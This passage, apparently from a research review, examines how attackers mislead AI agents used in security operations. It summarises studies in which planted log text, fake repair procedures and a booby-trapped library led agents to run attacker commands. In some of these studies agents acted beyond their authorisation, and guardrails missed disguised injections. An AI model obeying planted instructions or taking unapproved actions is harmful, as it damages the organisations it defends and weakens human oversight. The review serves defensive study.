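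An attacker can also make false comments more effective by tailoring them to the tool. In *ALIBI* (unrelated to the malware study of the same name), Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four code-checking tools built on Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. One fixed false comment reversed between 2.6% and 17.3% of the tools' correct verdicts, while comments tailored to each tool's reasoning reversed more than 90%. Thornton used fixed comments, so his result doesn't show how well tailored ones would work against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

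### Which reasoning weaknesses could an attacker exploit?

The earlier sections described several mistakes that AI tools make even when no attacker is involved. The table shows how far researchers have got in turning four of these mistakes into attacks.

| Weakness | What the attacker must influence | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating an empty search as proof of safety | Whether matching records exist | None to change address; control of a machine to stop or delete its logs | Reasonable inference |
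| Anchoring on an early explanation | The first plausible cause that the agent meets | Ability to get text or events into the logs | Planted explanations demonstrated; effect of order untested |
| Linking events on surface similarity | Names, timing and other shared features | None for web requests; a foothold for files and programs inside the network | Demonstrated in code analysis; reasonable inference for logs |
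| Stopping too soon | How complete the first finding looks, or how much material surrounds the real evidence | Often a foothold; none to create noise | Decoys untested; sheer volume demonstrated on code |

GPT-4.1 agents on ALERT-BENCH dismissed at least 80% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing, so an attacker who could cause empty searches would probably benefit. In the web-server example, logging in from a second address could be enough to cause one. Intruders often change addresses anyway to get around blocks, so they may exploit this weakness without knowing an AI is involved. Deleting records is harder because the intruder would need control of the server, and the SIEM might already have its own copies.

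Attackers are only one reason for missing records. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of AI-led attack investigations, also lists faulty filtering, failed collection and logging that isn't detailed enough. An agent can't tell which of these causes is responsible from an empty result alone, and it may guess. In *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026), Gemini blamed hardware failures and damaged files for an outage whose real cause, a product defect, did not appear in the logs. Wang and colleagues found in SecLog-Bench that models do not reliably withhold judgement when the evidence is insufficient.

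Anchoring means giving too much weight to whichever explanation comes first. The web-server intruder might begin with a burst of requests that looks like a routine scan, so the agent already has a harmless explanation when it reaches the successful login. The AIOps study shows that agents adopt planted explanations, but it does not isolate anchoring. In the run that Pasquini and colleagues describe step by step, the GPT-4o agent encountered the planted text only at the fifth of six steps. A better test would give an agent the same records in different orders and compare its verdicts.

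Linking similar events is a hard shortcut to give up because it often works. In the same outage, Gemini correctly linked three chains of events based on their timing and similar names, although no record connected them. An attacker could exploit this habit by making an innocent employee's activity resemble the intrusion, or by making the parts of one attack look unrelated.

Even fields that an attacker can't write to may mislead an agent. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that cloud services issue temporary credentials for each session. If a tool groups records by credential, one intruder with five sessions looks like five intruders. If it groups them by network address, unrelated people who share an address look like one person.

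The clearest demonstration of this weakness is in code analysis, where *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) shows that models can recognise a familiar piece of code and overlook a small but important bug in it, and that attackers can use this to hide bugs. False flags such as the one in the Olympic malware exploit the same reliance on familiar patterns in human analysts. These cases suggest, but do not show, that an attacker could reliably make an agent link the wrong events in a company's logs.

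A decoy could mislead an agent that stops investigating too soon. The intruder might upload one obviously malicious file and another that resembles the website's own software. The agent finds the obvious file, which seems to explain the whole intrusion, and writes its report without finding the second file, which keeps the intruder's access open. None of these studies tested such a decoy, but agents leave useful sources unread even without one. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents on faults in data processing and found that those using GPT-5 consulted a readable list of reported incidents in only 3.5% of cases. When the researchers removed the build and test logs, in case the agents were relying on those instead, the figure rose to only 5.9%. Telling the agents explicitly about the list largely solved the problem for GPT-5.

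Attackers can also hide evidence in a large volume of other data. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that AI detection of malicious code fell to 12–18% for files larger than 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments in them. But large volumes of data can also hinder attackers. In the AIOps study, an online shop produced so much other telemetry that the agents were less likely to read the planted text.

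### What is new compared with fooling people?

Investigators have long faced false and missing evidence. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Harris that listed destroying, hiding and counterfeiting evidence as ways to defeat a forensic examination. Attackers were also forging log entries well before language models were used to read them.

AI makes some of this faster. A person may take hours to reach an alert and may ask a colleague about anything odd. An agent can start as soon as the attacker triggers the alert, and the attacker can try again if the first attempt fails. Speed also helps the defender, because the agent can check a second source for every alert, which no human team could do with tens of thousands of alerts a day.

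As with planted instructions, an attacker may be able to rehearse the attack on a copy of the tool, but not on the analyst who will be on duty. The gap between fixed and tailored comments in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study suggests that rehearsal could help a great deal. It doesn't guarantee success, because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and a tool in a real SOC will process other records alongside the planted ones.

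The biggest change may be that many organisations share one product. Analysts at different SOCs have different habits, but false evidence that an attacker has tested on one copy of a product could work against many of its customers. Breitinger and colleagues point out that the attacker has to guess the right product and version, because vendors probably change the AI's instructions with each release. A vendor can also fix a weakness for every customer at once if someone notices it.

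Models can also catch some false evidence that people miss. Breitinger and colleagues describe a photograph whose stored location doesn't match the scene it shows. The location looks plausible by itself, and an examiner doing a routine review wouldn't compare the two. A model could compare them for every photograph on the disk, if the tool gives it both the picture and the location.

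## What happens when a misled AI can change systems?

A misled agent can do more harm if it can isolate machines, disable accounts, alter settings or run commands than if it can only read data. In the web-server example, an agent might block the intruder's first address, declare the incident over and leave the attack running from a second address. It might isolate the wrong server and take the company's website offline, which could be what the intruder wanted. Or it might run a command the intruder planted in a log, using its own permissions to do something the intruder never had permission to do.

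The AIOps agents in the previous section proposed an attacker's harmful repair in about 90% of trials. Other researchers have also given agents the tools to act on their proposals.

### Acting before checking

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of simulated incidents. An attacker sends a phishing email, logs in with a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. The attack keeps advancing unless the model stops it. Each model handled 40 incidents, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

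| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

A wrong action means isolating, blocking or resetting something that had no part in the attack. When the models acted, they also identified the real threat, so a typical mistake was to stop the intruder but also act against something uninvolved. They took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Only 38–54% of their actions came after they had looked up reliable evidence about the target.

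Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 18 of the 40 incidents, the fewest of any model, but it did nothing in 15, and every incident contained a real attack. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3. Its caution seems to have prevented some disruption but left some attacks running.

Barnes also planted instructions in the evidence, and counted an action as steered if it used a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious overrides steered an action in at most 7% of incidents, while text that fitted the situation did so in 15–25%. Most of the wrong actions were therefore probably not caused by planted instructions.

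The models are all about a year old. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the agents to use these tools. The study also did not compare the agents with human analysts, who sometimes isolate the wrong machine too.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems would run commands planted in the logs. The benchmark has 42 texts, 32 containing an attack and 10 serving as harmless controls. They cover five kinds of cloud record, such as error reports and software build output. As in the AIOps study, an outsider could plant some of the attacks just by causing an error.

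Shah tested eight models with three versions of their instructions. The neutral version allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. The second added an instruction to report its findings without carrying out any fixes. The third instructed it to carry out fixes directly. Each model saw each text five times under each version, for a total of 160 attack trials per model and version. The test software intercepted every command, so none of them ran.

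| Model | Planted command, neutral instructions | Planted command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, attack logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
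| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

(The last two columns are for the neutral instructions.)

The first column counts only trials in which the agent's first dangerous command copied the planted one exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did this, but it tried to run some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones. The planted text may have pushed it towards risky fixes of its own. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless logs than in the attack trials.

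Llama 3.3 70B tried to run dangerous commands when given 44% of the harmless logs. Some of those logs described old incidents and the commands that had fixed them, so an agent that repeats the commands it reads could do damage even without an attacker.

The form of the planted text affected the results, as it did in the earlier tests on log summaries. GPT-4o did not follow one obvious override in any of five trials, but it ran a command disguised as the company's own repair procedure in all five trials with that version. Devstral 2 123B also ran the disguised command, and its output cited the solution documented in the logs as the reason.

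### Does it help to tell the model not to act?

When told not to carry out fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, and all eight stopped running dangerous commands on harmless logs. The six most serious attacks tried to make the agent run the attacker's own code. The models did so in 108 of 240 trials with the neutral instructions, 114 when told to carry out fixes, and 8 when told not to.

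Llama 3.3 70B still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. This defence is weak because the agent kept its tools and was only told not to use them, and planted text can lead an agent to ignore an instruction. Removing the tools would have brought the rate to zero for every model. Even then, an agent could recommend the planted command in its report and a person could run it. Shah counted only the commands that agents tried to run themselves.

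### Why did the guardrails miss the attacks?

Cloud companies sell guardrails, separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Shah ran the 32 attack texts through several of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught only the most obvious override, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's guardrail doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never checked the logs.

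The filters did recognise the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting around them. Timestamps, service names and error messages apparently make a planted command look like ordinary operational text. Checking the commands an agent was about to run worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command is recognisable whatever led the agent to run it.

Google told Shah that its reward programme for reporting flaws does not cover ways around its AI guardrails. Shah also reported the results to Microsoft.

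A model may detect an attack and still carry out part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged an attack in 115 of its 160 trials and tried a dangerous command in 31. Shah concludes that detecting an attack doesn't prevent a model from acting, but these counts don't show that, because they total less than 160 and the two groups of trials might not overlap. A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence for the conclusion. The model identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but it still tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

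LogJack's agents could run any command, so a commercial product with fewer permissions would probably do less harm. On the other hand, Shah wrote the attack texts by hand in advance and did not adapt them to each model. The Hacker News (2026) describes a related attack in which the security company Tenet used a fake bug report in an error-tracking service to mislead coding agents, and succeeded 85% of the time.

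### When the agent becomes the way in

A SOC might ask an agent to examine a suspicious file or check whether an outside software library is safe. *Double Agents* (Milanov and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2026) demonstrates an attack on this kind of work, called Friendly Fire. The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked coding agents to test its security. The added documentation presented a malicious program as part of the project's routine security checks. The agents ran it without asking for approval, which gave the attacker control of a program on the user's machine.

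The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Both were standard installations with an optional setting switched on, "auto-mode" in Claude Code and "auto-review" in Codex. With these settings, an AI classifier approves commands it labels safe and stops only for those it labels risky. Milanov and Khlaaf did not show that the attack works when a person has to approve every command.

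They also stopped once their program had started, without trying to gain administrator rights, reach other machines or escape from a sandbox. AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate to compare with LogJack's percentages. In July 2026, The Hacker News knew of no real attacker who had used the attack.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that ran the malicious program, although it ran none of the attacker's code in 90 LogJack trials. The two tests used different tasks and tools, and their attacks were also prepared differently. LogJack used the same fixed texts on every model, while Milanov and Khlaaf had watched how Claude Code checks a program before running it and prepared their files to pass those checks. A low attack success rate against fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has studied the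 product.

The same files then worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. Claude Code has stopped cruder attempts, including one in which the maintainer of a testing tool planted an instruction to delete code.

The attack fell outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws, but Milanov and Khlaaf contacted them anyway. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* says neither company had answered its request for comment by publication. There was no patch because the researchers consider the problem a design weakness.

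They advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. That last condition would rule out almost everything a SOC does with AI, including read-only triage, and one successful attack on four models is too little evidence for such a broad rule. The evidence better supports a narrower rule, that an agent examining untrusted material should not be able to run it on an important machine.

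A sandbox that holds no passwords and has no network access would help with that. AI Now Institute objects that attackers can escape from sandboxes, and Claude Code's sandbox had flaws that allowed this in 2026. But an escape requires a second flaw, whereas in the tested set-up, according to The Hacker News, the program started directly on the user's machine.

### Giving the agent a short list of actions

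Another approach is to let the agent act, but only in a few ways. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model chooses an "intent" from a fixed list and never writes a command itself. It can choose to block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script. It also supplies the target, called the argument, such as the address to block.

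Ordinary software then checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form. For example, a request to block an address must contain a valid address. The software inserts the argument into a ready-made command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters before sending it to the machine. Planted commands like those in LogJack can't reach the machine, because the model can't pass on any commands.

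The system's other part is a proxy, a program that sits between the SOC's tool and its model. The proxy makes extra calls to the model to check the input for planted instructions and the answer for sensitive data. Koutidis and colleagues tested it with Phi-4 14B, a small open model, on 200 attack texts and 1,000 harmless log lines.

| | Attack texts detected | Harmless lines blocked | Median time |
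|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 0 of 1,000 | 0.31 seconds |
| Model with proxy | 189 of 200 (94.5%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 14.14 seconds |

These figures measure how well the proxy spots suspicious text and don't cover the fixed list of actions. A version that used a smaller model to decide which inputs needed the full check cut the median time to 0.18 seconds but detected only 58% of the attacks.

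The proxy was tested on a fixed set of 200 texts, not against attackers who adapt to it. Of these texts, 150 were realistic log entries containing prompts from public benchmarks that test whether chatbots will answer harmful requests. Such a request probably stands out in a server log far more than a false repair procedure does. The other 50 disguised similar prompts, for example by encoding them, and the proxy's own instructions mentioned encoded text. No category consisted of false claims that the security team had approved the activity, the kind that most often fooled GPT-4o-mini into labelling attacks harmless. The set also had no instructions spread over several log entries.

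Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past all eight defences tested. The 94.5% is best read as a measure of the proxy's performance against known, fairly conspicuous text.

An attacker might also exploit the filter by adding an obvious override instruction to a log, so that the proxy blocks the log and the main model never analyses it. A SOC that treated the blocked alert as dealt with would miss the attack, so a blocked alert needs the same escalation as a refusal.

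### The right kind of action on the wrong target

Koutidis and colleagues also ran the whole system on 54 simulated alerts, and the model generated 41 action requests. Thirty-six were correct requests to block an address used to guess passwords. One was a request to stop a process, but its target came from the wrong field, and the argument check would have rejected it. The other four were requests to block the address of an intruder who was using a valid account, when the correct action was to disable the account.

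The researchers count those last four as contained because blocking an address is on the list, but neither the list nor the argument check would have stopped them. They did no harm because the whole test required manual approval and the system carried out no actions. If the system had acted on its own, the intruder could have logged in again from another address with the same account.

The damage can be worse when the target is wrong. In one of the LevelBlue demonstrations described earlier, text planted in a log made a summary name a payroll computer as the source of an attack. Suppose an agent with permission to isolate machines reads that log and asks to isolate the payroll computer. The software approves the request because isolation is an allowed action, the computer exists, and its name has the right form. The company then can't pay its staff, and the real attacker carries on from somewhere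 else.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, propose a further check, which requires the target to appear in the records the agent retrieved. This would catch a target the model invented, but it wouldn't protect the payroll computer, because the attacker put the computer's name in those records. Barbieri and colleagues had not yet built the check into their system and only applied it to the results afterwards.

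Their tests show how precise an action sometimes has to be. One outside address received both the attacker's traffic and the test network's own monitoring data, through different ports. GPT-5.2 requested a block on only the attacker's port. An action that blocks a whole address, like the one on Koutidis and colleagues' list, would have cut off the defenders' monitoring as well.

Strict checks can also leave an attack running. In 18 simulated attacks, the agents stopped 13, usually within about a minute of starting work. In four others, the software rejected the model's answer because the final report was missing, and the attacker went on to infect seven machines and steal four files each time. Three of those failures involved GPT-4o-mini. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written eight properly formatted reports earlier but left the report out of its last message. Every test contained an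 attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would block harmless activity when there is no intruder.

Turning an automatic defence against its owner is an old idea. In 2007, dcid showed in *Log injection* that an outsider could use text to make three popular tools block an address they chose. The tools block addresses after repeated failed logins, and one of them could be made to lock everybody out of a server. The fix was to make the tools stricter about where in a log entry they looked for the address. A SOC can similarly have its software take the target from a field that the server fills in, and ignore any name or address that the model found in a visitor's text.

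It can also limit what the agent may target. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, an early version of automatic isolation in Microsoft Defender works only on employees' workstations, leaving out servers and other critical machines. That rule would keep the company's website online even if the AI were misled, but it would protect the payroll computer only if someone had marked it as critical. Microsoft also says Defender takes automatic containment actions only with detectors that are right at least 99% of the time in real use. Even then, up to ten of every thousand actions could hit something harmless, and an average over ordinary use doesn't measure how the detectors perform against someone trying to trigger them.

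## Can a second AI check the first one's conclusions?

Even when a fixed list of permitted actions stops an agent from running an attacker's command, the agent can still blame the wrong machine. Some systems therefore have an AI review each conclusion before anyone relies on it.

### When the AI reviews its own verdict

Tsegai and colleagues ran five methods on ALERT-BENCH with GPT-4.1, and in two of them the model reviewed its own answers. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

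| Method | Attacks missed before review | Attacks missed after | False alarms before review | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 109 | 115 | 8 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 104 | 158 | 16 | 69 |

(Some of these counts follow from the published F1 scores.)

A review helps only if more than half of its changes are right, but here only about one in six were. That is not much better than reversing verdicts at random, which would have been right about one time in ten because about nine in ten of the first verdicts were already correct.

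The reviews took place in the same context as the investigation, so the model reread the alert, the search results and its own reasoning. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. A model can interpret an empty login search as reassuring on the first reading and suspicious on the second. It can't determine which is right without searching elsewhere.

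Models also seem to overlook mistakes more readily in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors in text from elsewhere, and it reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for their own errors. Making a model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" led it to correct more of its own errors, so it already had the ability to correct them.

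Running the review in a new session might therefore help, but the evidence is thin. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in code and documents. A review in a fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh one. Song also had to discard one run because its records might not have been genuine model output.

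Self-review works on some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports large gains, especially on problems that take several steps of reasoning, and steadier gains when the models consulted outside resources. A model can recheck a calculation using only the information it already has, but in triage the deciding fact may be in a log it never searched.

### One agent investigates, another objects, a third decides

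Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA after seeing these failures. It divides the work among agents that can all use the same model but have separate contexts. An alert goes through four steps.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a shared record that nobody can overwrite. The record distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
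2. The Strategist commits to a verdict, citing the entries that support it.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the record, then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for something specific that is missing. It can't run searches itself.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. If something important is missing, it can send the Strategist back to look, for up to three rounds in all.

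In one example, the alert recorded a successful login to a mail server from an address inside the company. The Strategist found seven successful logins to that account in three minutes and labeled them an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because they looked automated. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program that kept reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge accepted this argument and correctly dismissed the alert.

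The evidence was weaker than that outcome suggests. An intruder already inside the network with a stolen password could have left the same seven records. All 433 alerts of this type in the sample were harmless, so ALERT-BENCH can't show whether AIDA would recognise such an intruder.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt, the best of the five earlier methods, missed 40.4%. AIDA's F1 score was 0.958. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were false alarms. A script that knew two alert rules would do even better on this sample. One of the seven alerts AIDA missed was one of only two raised when the intruder gained administrator rights.

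Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.109. That would come to roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day at the alert volumes of the supercomputing centre described earlier.

### What produced the improvement?

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA without some of its agents on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

| Agents | Attacks missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | F1 | Tokens per alert |
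|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

(The counts follow from the published precision and recall.)

The Strategist alone performed almost as well as the full system. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in F1 runs from −0.004 to 0.093, so there may be no real difference. Both versions missed four attacks. The full system raised four fewer false alarms but used more than five times as many tokens.

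Only removing the Judge had a clear effect, lowering F1 by 0.057 with an interval that excludes zero. Without a Judge, the Adversary made the decision, so the result shows that an agent whose job is to find objections shouldn't make the final decision, not that a judge improves on one good investigator.

Across the full set of 1,247 alerts, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times. Each time it correctly dismissed a false alarm, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. The Strategist's own verdicts must therefore have missed the same seven attacks, and the Judge's review did not help lower the missed-attack rate. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never asked for more evidence.

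Much of that fall probably comes from the Strategist's instructions. The Strategist is told to treat a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, and to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds nothing. It is also told that when someone is scanning a system, the alert's own text may be the only sign. Scans caused nearly all the attack alerts in this sample, so that last instruction suits the test unusually well. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. Still, a SOC could try similar instructions on its existing tool without building a team of agents.

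The review cut false alarms from 43 to 12. At the same rates, it would spare analysts about 3,000 false alarms on a day with 100,000 alerts.

The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents. With Qwen3.5 9B, the full system matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 on the smaller set, but with Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.098. Extra rounds of investigation led GPT-OSS 120B to correct seven wrong verdicts without making any correct ones wrong, but led Llama 3.1 8B to correct 18 and make 33 correct ones wrong.

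In a second simulated attack, which included data theft and a malicious file upload, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The alert it missed came from the intruder's scan for hidden web pages. The Strategist looked for other requests for the same page, but the intruder had requested it only once, so the Strategist found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge read the same incomplete record and agreed to dismiss the alert. A search for the intruder's network address would presumably have revealed the other requests.

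### What if every reviewer reads the same planted data?

That mistake happened without any deception by an attacker. Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA against planted evidence or instructions, and they warn that it may make mistakes when an attacker has influenced the evidence. Hiding the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary keeps a bad argument from spreading, but a false statement in the logs still reaches all three agents.

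The stricter rule for dismissals should protect against empty searches, because finding nothing is no longer enough to close an alert. But it may make planted evidence more valuable to attackers. The Judge now needs a harmless explanation to close the alert, and the web-server intruder's false claim to be a security scanner is that sort of explanation.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) measured how false information affects a group of agents, using general questions rather than security ones. Three agents running the same model (Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS) debated each question after one or more of them had read a false passage chosen to be misleading. When one agent had read the passage, debating was no better than voting without discussion. When two or three had read it, debating often beat voting, by up to 24 percentage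 points. However, when all three had read it, their accuracy was 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that hadn't.

Becker and colleagues then added a verifier to debates with one misled agent. The verifier listed unsupported claims before the vote, but it never improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable worked better. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. A SOC could easily add such a warning, although a similar one barely protected GPT-4o-mini's log summaries in the tests described earlier.

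Groups do better when the false information reaches only some members. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted false documents in only some agents' collections. Debate among GPT-4o agents cut the attack success rate to 74% of the single-agent rate. But when the agents could also use office tools, planted instructions led to more unauthorised reading and writing than with one agent. In one case, agents allowed only to update an address made a payment, which the single agent had not done. An AI reviewer is therefore safer if it cannot take actions itself.

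### Does a different model help?

Two reviewers let an attack through only when both of them miss it. Suppose they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent, and higher if both tend to fail on the same alerts. The share that both miss is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each reviewer misses 10% of attacks, that change would cut the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. If the model from the other family misses 15% of attacks, the share both miss rises to 4.3%.

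Measurements showed little benefit from using a second model from a different family. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second measurement method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Both methods used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to determine their judgements, so the figures may differ for written answers.

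Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. People disagreed about many of these questions, so the overlap might be smaller for alerts with a clear answer. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so replacing every model with a better one may not reduce the overlap.

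It is also hard to tell whether a second reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is a better one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by another model found 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of small models usually scored between the best and worst teams built from a single model.

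Checking with a different model seems most useful when an attacker controls one of the agents. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues had three Llama-3.1-70B agents discuss maths problems, with one of them arguing for a wrong answer. When both honest agents had first answered correctly, at least one of them ended with a wrong answer 31% of the time. Replacing one honest agent with gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6%, though the replacement may simply have been better at maths. In a separate test, the benefit disappeared when the new model was the malicious one. A planted log entry is harder to defend against because it reaches every agent that reads the log.

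Different models can also respond differently to the same planted instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that text optimised by software to control Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Text written by people seems to work better across models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants, in which attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time. A second model may catch an attack aimed at the first, but a SOC shouldn't rely on it.

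### Checking against different data

A reviewer with access to other records could catch mistakes that rereading would not reveal. For example, it could check the company's list of approved tests, which an outsider normally can't edit. AIDA's Adversary can't do this because it has no search tools. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the system access to approved maintenance and change records, but they have not tested this. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, similarly recommends comparing different kinds of telemetry and refusing to act when the evidence is too weak.

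There are often other records a second AI could use to check the first one's conclusions. In APTInvestBench, Wang and colleagues found that 63.4% of the attacker's actions supported by the full logs could be established from more than one set of records. Those sets aren't necessarily independent, because they may share some records or come from the same hacked machine. An intruder who controls that machine could falsify several of its logs at once.

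Counting how many records agree does not help either if the attacker produced most of them. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a defence that removes planted documents by finding those that differ from the rest, but its guarantee holds only when most of the documents are genuine. A narrow search may return mostly the intruder's own entries, as with the log summaries described earlier.

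## Do human analysts catch the AI's mistakes?

A second AI often reads the same records as the first and makes some of the same mistakes, so most SOCs still rely on a person to check the result. That check works only if the person disagrees with the AI when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, makes people less likely to do so.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two kinds of error people make when they trust AI too much. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server because the AI wrongly flagged it as hacked. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the AI raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice.

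People also miss attacks when they work without AI. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails without help, and they labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails legitimate. To measure automation bias, a study therefore has to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who don't, and include cases where the AI is wrong, but few security studies do both.

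### How Microsoft tested its phishing agent

The most useful exception is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) divided 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft into three groups. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdicts |
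|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown, with a short explanation |

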